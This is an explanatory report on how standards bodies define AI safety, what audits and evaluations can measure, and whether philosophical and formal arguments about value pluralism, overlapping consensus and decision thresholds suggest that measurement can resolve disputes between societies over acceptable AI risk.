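# Disagreement between societies about what counts as safe AI, and whether auditing can resolve it

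## What it means to call an AI system safe, and what an audit checks

Governments, cultures and political camps disagree about which behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) is harmful, how much risk from it is tolerable, and who has the authority to decide. One response is to test AI models more thoroughly and have independent auditors check the models and the companies that build them. How far this can bring the parties together depends on what they disagree about, which in turn depends on what "safe" means. Standards bodies, whose documents manufacturers and regulators work from, have used much the same definition since the 1980s, and it involves both measurement and judgement.

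### Estimating a risk and judging it acceptable

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are federations of national standards bodies that prepare international standards. Their *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), known as Guide 51, advises drafters of any standard that touches on safety. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The first edition (ISO/IEC, 1990) had "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but the change of adjective makes no difference because the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. Neither definition requires zero risk. The 2014 edition even advises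 drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

Guide 51 divides risk assessment into two steps. Risk analysis identifies the hazards and estimates the risk, and risk evaluation determines whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. Engineers can do the analysis with accident records, tests and models, but the evaluation needs a limit, which accident records can't provide. The guide says the limit can depend on the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness, among other things. It also calls for a review of the limit when new technology makes further risk reductions affordable, so an unchanged product can stop being considered safe.

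William Lowrance had drawn the same distinction in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which says that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. The book gives "Measuring risk" and "Judging safety" separate chapters. In *Public safety* (1976), an editorial on the book in the magazine *Physics Today*, Harold Davis wrote that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety. He said "they can only measure or estimate risk", and the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies the idea to AI in almost the same words and calls acceptability a social notion, not a technical one.

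In ordinary speech, benefits can make an activity acceptable without making it safe. A mountaineer may accept a climb that nobody would call safe, because the summit is worth the danger. But regulators usually have to decide whether people may sell or use a product, and Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued against considering a technology's risks apart from its benefits. Even someone who leaves benefits out of the definition of safety still has to say which losses count and how bad they are.

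In the simplest version, the risk *R* of a harmful event is its probability *p* times its severity *s*, and a system is safe when *R* does not exceed a limit *T*. Setting *T* is most plainly a value choice (a decision about what matters, how much, or for whom, which the facts alone do not fix), but so is choosing how to measure *s*. Analysts commonly measure severity in deaths, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and other measures of severity give other measures of risk. Suppose a medical chatbot has one chance in a hundred, each year, of leaking a million patients' records. The risk is close to zero if severity is counted in deaths and 10,000 a year if it is counted in people who lose their privacy, and neither figure is mistaken.

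Habli goes further and describes risk itself as a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify. One need not go that far to accept that the line between estimating and judging is not always clear. The distinction is still useful, because once the parties have agreed what to count in *s*, tests and records can narrow the estimate of *p*, and people with opposed politics can arrive at the same number.

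### Standards, evaluations and audits

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets definitions, methods or requirements for a product or process. An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model does or can do. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria. The standard sets the criteria, the evaluation measures, and the auditor compares the measurement with the criteria. (The vocabulary holds a trap: "risk evaluation" in Guide 51 means the judgement, whereas AI researchers use "evaluation" for the measurement.)

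An audit covers more than a test does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that the auditor should be independent and the standards set in advance. A company that chooses its standards after seeing the results can always choose ones that it meets.

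Many of the qualities people want from an AI system, such as safety and fairness, are constructs, which means that nobody can observe them directly. Testers must instead rely on chosen indicators, such as the share of answers that human raters label harmful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to safeguard construct validity, the degree to which a test captures the quality it is named after. A measurement can contain an unstated value choice, because whoever writes the raters' instructions decides much of what counts as harm.

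The threshold is the measured value at which the verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Older industries state their thresholds as probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The formal results below cover how such figures are derived.

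Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has little of this kind. Its developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do specified things. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy, because it indicates that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines how likely or severe the harm would be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Progress has been uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' safety policies, gives one developer 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because phrases such as an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level of risk leave the decision to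 the company.

An auditor given a criterion like that has nothing firm to compare a measurement with. AI auditing practice is also unsettled. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace audits of how a system's parts work together use external auditors, follow a traceable process based on a standard or certification framework, and gather evidence at the same level as the fault in question. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it, and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in late 2024, so it doesn't cover later work.

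Even with better audits, someone would still have to decide what counts as safe. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, at the highest of which auditors could rule out material deception by the company, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. Higher levels make an audit's findings more believable but don't change the threshold a system has to meet. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) makes this point formally for a different kind of audit, which checks whether an AI system's symbols mean what they should. If two auditors apply different standards to the same system, only the audit results vary. The proof is nearly immediate, because the definitions separate the system's properties from the auditor's standard, but the result is useful because it shows that two conflicting audit reports need not contain an error.

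### Five points of disagreement

Disputes about safe AI can concern the facts, which harms count, how to weigh them, how much risk is tolerable, or who may decide. These five categories are this report's own, and a real dispute usually involves several of them at once.

People disagree about how much open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, add to the danger of misuse beyond what closed models and sources other than AI already make possible. Evidence can narrow this factual dispute, but even here the parties must first agree on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly riskier than the last, the total risk can rise substantially while each comparison looks reassuring.

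Safety standards differ on which harms count. Guide 51 covers injury or damage to people's health, to property and to the environment. ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard examined in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), covers only physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also includes property, the environment and animals. Habli notes that some writers on AI safety extend harm to discrimination, misinformation, invasion of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. A hiring model that marks down older applicants does not injure anyone's health, so whether it is a safety problem depends on which list of harms is used.

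People who agree on the list may still weigh its items differently. A robotaxi that meets a situation it cannot handle may stop where it is, which makes a crash less likely but can also block a fire engine. By the time Koopman and Widen wrote, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, though none had been definitively shown to have harmed anyone. Both dangers are physical and count as safety concerns, but people can disagree about how much added delay for someone in a burning building is acceptable for a given amount of protection for the passenger and nearby pedestrians.

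Robotaxis also raise the question of how much risk is tolerable. Waymo and Cruise promoted a test called positive risk balance, which a robotaxi passes if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen argue that passing this test is not enough, partly because a comparable human baseline is hard to establish and partly because a good average can hide risk that has moved from one group to another. Someone could accept every crash statistic the companies publish and still think a machine should meet a stricter limit than human drivers do.

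Standards and proposals also differ on who may decide what counts as safe. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers estimate the risks of their most advanced models and compare them with acceptance levels that they themselves set in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns the task of setting those levels in principle to regulators acting through democratically legitimate processes, and Fischhoff wanted the views of everyone exposed to the risk. Guide 51 allows a drafting committee to assess the risk itself or leave the assessment to the manufacturer. UL 4600 delegates more, because whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe, also has latitude to define what "safe" means in it.

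### One audit report in three countries

In a hypothetical audit, a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and raters flag 30 of the answers as harmful, a rate of 3 percent. The audit allows at most 2 percent, so the chatbot fails. Three countries receive the report, and none of them simply adopts its verdict.

Country A accepts the 2 percent limit but disputes the test. The questions were in English, but its citizens speak another language. The sample of 1,000 is also small. If the questions were a random draw from real use, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 4 percent. A postpones its decision. Country B accepts the test and the limit but disputes what the raters flagged. Twelve of the 30 flagged answers mock a head of state, which B regards as ordinary political speech. Removing them leaves 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 percent, so B approves the chatbot under the original limit. Country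 C accepts the test and all 30 flags. It has few doctors and lawyers and expects its people to benefit greatly from the chatbot, so it sets its own limit of 5 percent and approves the chatbot.

More testing could end the dispute with A, provided the two sides agree on whose use the sample should represent. If the auditor draws 10,000 questions from real use in A's language and the rate is again 3 percent, the range shrinks to about 2.7 to 3.3 percent.

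The same 10,000 questions would not change B's mind. Raters would flag about 300 answers and B would strike out about 120 of them, which is the same disagreement over ten times as many answers. Evidence could change B's mind only if its objection rested on a factual belief, such as that mockery of this kind never leads to violence. A more exact figure would change C's mind only if the rate turned out to be above 5 percent. B and C both approved the first chatbot, but they used different criteria. If a second chatbot had 40 flagged answers, none of them about politics, C would approve it and B would reject it. If a treaty obliged all three to accept one verdict, they would have to settle whose criterion to apply, and therefore who may decide.

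Several kinds of evidence are relevant to these disputes. Philosophical argument can show whether facts could ever settle them, and much of that argument depends on value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict. Formal results establish the limits of any rule for measuring values or combining people's judgements. Official texts record what governments have committed to on paper, while surveys and rating studies show how far people in different places differ over the same question or AI output. Experiments in deliberation test whether discussion reduces disagreement. Audits of actual models and companies are the most direct evidence on whether measurement ends a dispute, but they are recent. The history of standard-setting, in food safety and now in AI, can show what happens to a value choice once a committee has written it into a technical document.

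## Philosophical arguments about whether facts can settle conflicts of value

In the hypothetical audit above, Countries B and C each kept their own verdict no matter how many questions the auditor added. Perhaps they hold different values, and no fact could show either to be wrong. Or perhaps at least one is making a mistake that better evidence or more honest reasoning would expose. Philosophers have long argued about which explanation fits moral disagreement in general, mostly without AI in mind. The answer affects how much anyone should expect from measurement.

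### Berlin's pluralism

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin did more than anyone else to make value pluralism known. He contrasted it with what he called monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monists assume that every genuine question has only one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all true answers are compatible. On this view, two societies that disagree about a value are like two surveyors who measure different heights for the same mountain. At least one is wrong, and a better instrument would show which.

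Berlin rejected all three assumptions. Liberty can conflict with equality or public order, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness. Two such values can clash even when everyone understands both, and neither always matters more. Berlin appealed to the ordinary experience of facing such choices, but he also thought that a world without these conflicts was incoherent, because ending them would mean giving up the values themselves. Experience alone doesn't establish that stronger claim, because a monist would also expect people to face hard choices, given how little they usually know when they choose.

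Critics, including Leo Strauss, objected that pluralism is just relativism. Berlin answered that relativists treat moral differences as matters of taste, like preferring coffee with or without milk. In a passage reproduced in Shunya's Notes' *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he insisted that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26", and that people can understand why others pursue values they don't pursue themselves. Conduct that nobody could make sense of, such as worshipping wood simply because it is wood, falls outside what he called the human horizon. People can also condemn actions they understand, and Berlin counted slavery and the Nazi gas chambers among the things that a shared moral core rules out.

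The coffee example does not separate the two positions well, because a mere difference of taste does not prevent understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who drink their coffee black have no trouble understanding those who take it white. A better distinction is that a pluralist holds some values to be valid for everyone, including people who fail to recognise them. Berlin thought liberty was one of these, although only a minority of people had ever treated it as a pre-eminent ideal. He also accepted that societies would balance it differently against other goods.

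A government therefore cannot answer every criticism by appealing to its culture, because a pluralist can still say that it has ignored a value that binds it. But two governments can recognise the same values, weigh them differently, and both stay within the human horizon. Such conflicts also occur within a single culture, so "the values of country X" usually means whichever balance currently prevails there.

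### Options that no common scale can rank

Berlin also thought that values could be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure fixes how much of one is worth how much of another. Readers disagree about how far he took this. In a radical version, values cannot be compared at all, so choosing between them means what Berlin sometimes called "plumping". A moderate version allows people to compare options case by case, and so to judge one product better than another, but denies that there is any master scale or formula, such as a fixed rate of exchange between privacy and security that holds everywhere.

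Recent work has focused on the options people choose between, each of which may contain several values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for the more extreme case in which no positive value relation holds between them.

It is not obvious that incommensurable options exist. If neither of two options is better, the natural conclusion is that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument, versions of which go back to the 1950s, is meant to block that conclusion. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with two careers:

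1. A particular career as a corporate lawyer (*A*) is neither better nor worse than a particular career as a philosopher (*B*).
2. The same legal career with an extra $1,000 (*A+*) is better than *A*.
3. *A+* is still not better than *B*.
4. If *A* and *B* were equally good, anything better than *A* would also be better than *B*, so *A+* would be better than *B*, which contradicts step 3.
5. Therefore *A* is not better than *B*, not worse than *B*, and not equally good.

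Philosophers whom Chang calls epistemicists reply that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, but people cannot tell. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A drinker can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. The drinker does not seem to be missing any further fact. Chang's answer works well for taste but less well for public disputes, because nobody can judge which of two policies is more just with the authority a drinker has over their own taste.

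Chang offers an abstract version for those cases. A legal career starts out so badly paid that it is worse than the philosopher's, and its pay rises a dollar at a time until it is better. If one dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so one dollar would turn a worse career into a better one, contradicting the premise. The two careers are therefore not equally good.

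John Broome and others suspect that vagueness explains this case. On their view it is neither true nor false that one career is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, even after someone has counted his hairs.

Chang argues that the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. The argument that such options are comparable assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one named Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is clearly better. If one small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so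 on up to Michelangelo. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, some other relation must.

Chang's reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it depends on the vagueness of "comparable" just as the puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap". Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that comparability does not come in degrees. Chang admitted that this reply might not be decisive, and Elson thinks it fails.

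Chang also concedes an exception to the argument for parity. Suppose two people's well-being is (10, 9) under one policy and (9, 10) under another. If one person's gain may not offset the other's loss, the policies are incomparable. But if the second policy is improved to (10, 10), it is better than the first, because one person gains and nobody loses. A small change has made an incomparable pair comparable, so the argument doesn't apply. Governments often refuse to accept losses to their own citizens in return for gains to foreigners, and when they refuse, real incomparability is harder to rule out.

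Of these accounts, only the epistemicist's offers much hope of ending a dispute by finding out more, and even then the missing knowledge may be impossible to get. Derek Parfit, who defended a relation he called rough equality, wrote that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two governments choosing between such options could read the same evidence, adopt opposite policies and both be reasoning correctly.

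But neither could reasonably keep changing its mind. Someone who treats law and music as on a par might swap a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then swap that for a still worse musical one, and end up worse off even though each step looked permissible. Chang's remedy is commitment. By committing to one option, a person can create a reason to stay with it. A government that committed to a standard would likewise have a good reason to keep it, even if its neighbour had an equally good reason to keep a different one.

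### Disputes about what a word should mean

People who have all the facts can also disagree because they mean different things by the same term. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. A test of the paint could settle it, because each side assumes that the other means the same thing by "painted in oils". People who dispute whether something is a work of art, or whether a country is democratic, cannot assume that they share a meaning.

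Gallie called concepts of the latter kind essentially contested and listed conditions for them. Applying the word to something praises it for a complex achievement whose parts people can rank in different orders. New circumstances can change the concept unpredictably. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and all sides trace their use of it back to an exemplar whose achievement they claim to continue. There is no general rule for deciding which use is best, although competition between the uses may improve them all.

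Suppose two people agree on every measurable fact about a country, including turnout, the independence of its courts and how often governments lose elections. One thinks democracy consists mainly in people's power to remove their rulers, and the other thinks it consists mainly in citizens taking part in decisions. They can still rank the country differently. Because they share an exemplar of democracy, they are disagreeing about the same thing, and using two different words would not settle the dispute.

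The word "safe" meets some of these conditions. Calling something safe praises it, and the word covers several kinds of harm that people can rank differently. But it has no obvious exemplar, and the standards bodies share a definition of it that moves the dispute to what counts as "tolerable". That dispute looks more like a disagreement about how to weigh harms and where to set limits than one about meaning.

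Philosophers still disagree about how to read Gallie's conditions and whether any concept meets them. It is also hard to show that a dispute will never end, because some long disputes have ended. People argued for centuries about what causes disease before evidence settled much of the argument. The argument about democracy may never end, or it may have lasted this long only because the parties have lacked the right facts or have had reasons for not accepting them.

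### The case that better evidence would narrow moral disputes

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone believes them. Several have argued that moral disagreement is shallower than it looks. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd compared moral inquiry with science. He took goodness to be a cluster of things that meet important human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. On his account, what belongs in the cluster is partly an empirical question, and people learn about it through experience, including experience of new social arrangements. He thought that agreement on the non-moral facts would remove almost all moral disagreement in ordinary life.

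Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) explains how a fact can correct a desire. Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell in a foreign country, longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead, and those are what is good for him. Railton extends the idea to a society, where what is morally right is roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. A society that ignores some members' interests tends to build up discontent, which pressures it to take more interests into account, though Railton does not claim that this pressure always succeeds.

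Realists commonly give three explanations for disagreement that remains. The parties may believe different things about the world, they may be protecting their own interests, or they may be reasoning badly because they are frightened, hurried or cut off from criticism. All three often applied to defenders of slavery, who held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, profited from the practice, and did not have to answer those people as equals. If objections to an AI system are like this, many of them rest on factual beliefs that the objectors have not noticed they hold.

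A well-known study, however, suggests that some moral disagreements do not rest on factual ones. The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s and found that they tolerated children's rough play with captured birds, which usually died soon afterward. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why their moral outlook differed from his own, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the disagreement was probably basic. A realist can reply that an outsider may have missed the relevant belief or misunderstood what the practice meant to the people involved. The case shows what evidence for a purely moral disagreement would look like, though one observer's account of one case cannot settle the question.

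Boyd and Railton would expect better measurement to reduce moral disagreement along with factual disagreement, especially among people with little to gain from either answer. Where moral disagreement persisted, they would expect to find an interest or a bias behind it. A follower of Berlin would also expect some narrowing, since many disputes contain factual errors, but would expect it to stop at a point where the parties agreed on the estimates and still disagreed because they cared most about different things. They would agree about extreme cases, however, because of the moral core that Berlin thought all societies share.

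These predictions are hard to test against each other because a realist can attribute any remaining disagreement to an undiscovered bias, and a pluralist can attribute any agreement to social pressure or the stronger party's influence. The two positions are also closer than their labels suggest, since Boyd accepted that some hard cases might have no determinate answer, and Berlin thought that some moral views were unacceptable. They differ largely over how much disagreement remains once the facts are known, which can vary from one dispute to the next. An audit that reports its measurements separately from its verdict would at least show where the parties disagree.

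### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People who cannot agree about values may still agree about a rule. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, developed this idea most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He began with what he called the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why people reach different conclusions without being stupid or selfish. Evidence is complex and conflicting, people give the same considerations different weights, all important concepts have unclear cases, and people's life experiences shape their judgments. Rawls concluded that a free society will always contain several reasonable religions and philosophies.

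Such a society can still have an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. They can then live under the same law without persuading one another to change outlooks. A religious believer may support freedom of worship because they think forced faith is worthless. A follower of Mill may support it because they think people flourish when they direct their own lives. Someone with no general theory may support it because they think that, on balance, it serves the various values at stake.

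There is an international precedent for agreeing on principles without agreeing on the reasons for them. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recounted that when a UNESCO committee drew up a list of human rights in the 1940s, someone expressed surprise that champions of violently opposed ideologies had accepted it. The answer was that they agreed about the rights on condition that no one asked them why.

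One objection is that such agreement will not last. If each side accepts the rule only because it suits its own purposes, it will drop the rule when its purposes or its power change. Rawls gave the example of sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and tolerated each other only while neither could win. He called this a *modus vivendi* and said that an overlapping consensus differs because people accept its principles on moral grounds. Believers who think that forced faith is worthless, for example, have no reason to start forcing it when they become the majority. Rawls also thought that a *modus vivendi* could grow into an overlapping consensus as people who had lived under a fair compromise came to value it for itself.

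That is a good answer when the parties really have their own moral reasons for the rule. It is less useful for distinguishing such agreement from a truce, because the two look alike until the balance of power shifts.

The other objection is that the agreement is thin. People can sign up to "freedom of expression" and then disagree about every case that matters. Maritain's committee could leave the reasons out of its list, but people need reasons to apply a right or weigh it against another. A defender of Rawls can reply that a thin agreement still excludes some things, and that people with different outlooks are most likely to agree about the worst harms. Berlin himself held that the first public obligation is "to avoid extremes of suffering". The official texts discussed below are evidence of whether rival states do agree about catastrophic risk.

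A more basic problem for disputes between societies is that Rawls designed the overlapping consensus for citizens of a constitutional democracy who already share a political culture and regard one another as free and equal. When he turned to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he included some non-liberal societies that he considered decent. He thought this wider group could agree only on principles much less demanding than those he proposed for a single liberal democracy.

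### Whether a procedure can take the place of an answer

If facts do not settle a conflict and no shared rule covers it, the parties might still agree on a fair way of deciding. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines this possibility for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act within suitable constraints. The paper separates the technical problem of making a system follow its constraints from the normative problem of what the constraints should be. An "epistocratic" approach leaves the normative problem to ethical theories or experts, and a democratic approach leaves it to the people the system affects.

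Solving the normative problem takes three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict. Reasonable people disagree at every step, and also about whether a correct answer exists, whether it is the same for everyone and how anyone could know it. A developer therefore can't defend a constraint just by showing that it is correct. Steingrüber and Baum call the missing justification a justificatory gap. Advocates of democratic approaches hope to fill it with a political justification. They argue that people who have had a say in a constraint can't complain that others merely imposed it on them.

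An older defence of democracy is that large groups tend to get things right. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters choose independently and that each has the same probability *p* of picking the correct one of two options. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With *p* at 0.6, a majority of three voters is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. With *p* at 0.4, the figures fall to 35 and 2 percent, so a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. Real voters also influence one another, so their choices are not independent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem also assumes a correct answer exists, and doubt about that is one source of the gap between facts and values.

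The defence they take more seriously concerns coercion. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers object to it. Someone who can easily buy meat elsewhere has no more reason to complain of coercion than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to use that assistant to shop, the designers are forcing their values on people who reject them. Democratic control might make this legitimate. A market with several differently aligned assistants might too, since it would remove the coercion without a vote, but someone harmed by another person's AI system cannot avoid the harm by choosing a different one.

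Steingrüber and Baum raise two objections to the democratic justification itself. The first is that a democratic procedure has its own normative assumptions, such as that votes should be free and equal, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. They call this the bootstrapping problem, because the procedure would have to justify itself before it could justify anything else. They also worry, as Rawls's critics do, that what everyone can accept will be too minimal to regulate an AI system, and that adding anything to make it effective would bring back the threat of coercion.

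Bootstrapping becomes a practical obstacle between societies that disagree about democracy. For example, two countries of 10 million people each might want a strict limit on some AI system while a country of 100 million wants a loose one, with each population united behind its government. The strict limit wins two to one if each country gets one vote, but the loose limit wins five to one if each person does. Choosing between treating states as equals and treating people as equals therefore practically decides the result. A government that does not hold elections at home may reject one vote per person on principle as well as for advantage. Even if all three governments accepted majority voting, they could run into the voting paradoxes that the formal results below describe.

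Pluralism does not easily resolve conflicts of value, and philosophers disagree about whether it supports liberalism. Berlin saw an affinity between the two, since people who face several good ways of living will want to choose among them for themselves. John Gray argued instead that if values are plural, liberal institutions have no universal claim either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Crowder, a leading defender of the link, now holds that pluralism supports liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. A democrat who offers voting as the neutral way to settle a conflict of values therefore has to defend it to people who regard it as one of the values in dispute.

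Societies might accept a common procedure for different reasons, as in an overlapping consensus. An autocratic government can sign a treaty to protect its sovereignty, and a democratic one can sign because its voters approve. But consent binds only the governments that give it, and each can withhold it until the terms suit. A procedure can probably settle what the facts leave open within a society whose members already accept it, and sometimes between societies on a particular matter. Where societies disagree about who may decide, a procedure mostly shifts the dispute to that question.

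Steingrüber and Baum do not think that experts alone can fill the gap either. An expert could handle moral uncertainty by multiplying an action's value under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is right, adding the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. Suppose an action has a value of +10 under a theory with a probability of 0.7, and −40 under a rival with a probability of 0.3. The total is 7 − 12 = −5, so the expert would reject the action if doing nothing scores zero. The sum makes sense only if both theories use the same scale, and incommensurability casts doubt on that. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, with safeguards against any one system becoming unavoidable. They leave open how to divide the work.

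### Accepting, ranking or reducing the conflict

A body that writes guidelines or approves products must decide before philosophers agree. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, compares three ways of handling a conflict between values and illustrates them with algorithms that help judges predict whether an offender will commit another crime. In his main example, the most accurate algorithm belongs to a company that keeps its workings secret, and no open one is equally accurate, so a court must choose between the most accurate algorithm and a transparent one.

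Petersen first asks whether the conflict is genuine or superficial. A superficial conflict disappears once people say more exactly what they mean. For example, if transparency does not require everyone to see the algorithm's inputs, the company may be able to be transparent and still keep its secret. An audit could help in that case, because an independent examiner with confidential access might provide all the transparency a court needs. But if defendants have a right to see for themselves how the algorithm assessed them, the conflict is genuine and an audit cannot remove it.

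Reducing all the values to one is the tidiest theoretical answer to a genuine conflict, but it leaves some disagreements unresolved. A utilitarian would choose whichever algorithm produces the most well-being, and would treat accuracy and transparency as means to it. The choice would then depend mostly on measurement. But people who accept well-being as the only basic value still disagree about whether it consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in a list of good things, and each answer needs a different measure. They may also disagree about whether secrecy does more harm than inaccuracy. The reduction also does nothing to persuade someone who thinks a defendant has a right to an explanation regardless of its effects.

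Ranking values avoids the need for a single measure. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over his other principles of justice, so no gain in economic equality could justify violating them. But a strict ranking has harsh consequences. If accuracy always comes before transparency, a secret algorithm that is right 70.1 percent of the time beats a fully open one that is right 70 percent of the time. Petersen found no detailed ranking of values in the literature on AI ethics, only a hint in a European Commission document that human flourishing, progress and innovation come above the rest. Even that ranking would not resolve conflicts within the top group, or between privacy and transparency, which rank below it.

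The remaining answer is to accept that some conflicts have no resolution and that neither option is morally preferable. This answer provides no way to identify such conflicts, so people may give up too early. Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends the view, warns against using it as an excuse for moral laziness. It also gives a court no way to decide a case. Petersen leaves open tossing a coin in some cases, but prefers public deliberation that hears everyone affected. The experiments described below offer some evidence of how much agreement deliberation can produce.

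Petersen concludes that acceptance is the most realistic of the three for people who have to make decisions. His case against monism is less conclusive than it might seem, because much of it shows only that monists would still disagree in practice, as would everyone else. The stronger reason for acceptance is that it does not require a society to adopt another's master value or order of priorities before talks can begin. But Petersen relies on a deliberative democracy to make the final choice, so the bootstrapping problem returns wherever the parties do not share one. Two such societies could accept that their conflict is genuine, measure what they would lose under each option, and then bargain over a common rule or keep separate ones.

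## Formal results on measuring and combining values

Two societies that accept each other's values as legitimate still need methods for turning measurements into decisions and for combining several preferences into one rule. Decision theorists, statisticians and economists have proved limits on what any such method can do. Much of this work concerns vaccines, courts and elections, but the same limits apply to AI developers and regulators.

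### How one probability leads to opposite decisions

Suppose a regulator must either release or block an AI system that has a probability *p* of causing serious harm. Releasing a harmful system costs C_harm. Blocking a harmless one costs C_block, which covers the benefits that people miss. The expected cost of releasing is *p* × C_harm, and the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Blocking is better when the first exceeds the second:

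*p* × C_harm > (1 − *p*) × C_block

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives the threshold:

*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula for automatic classifiers and credits it to Elkan. The threshold is 50 percent if wrongly releasing a system is as bad as wrongly blocking one, and it falls as wrongly releasing one becomes relatively worse.

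Two societies can agree that a system has a 2 percent probability of being unsafe and still disagree about whether to release it. This can happen even if neither has misread a test or made a mistake in arithmetic. If the first thinks a wrongful release would be 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, its threshold for blocking is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, so it releases the system. If the second thinks a wrongful release would be 100 times as bad, its threshold is 1/101, or 1.0 percent, so it blocks the system.

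Better measurement can still end this dispute, because the two societies disagree only about systems between 1.0 and 4.8 percent. The figure of 2 percent may mean that one system in 50 has a dangerous flaw and nobody can tell which. If someone invents a test that always finds the flaw and never gives a false alarm, both societies will release 49 of every 50 systems and block the other one. But a study that only confirms the 2 percent figure more precisely will not end the dispute.

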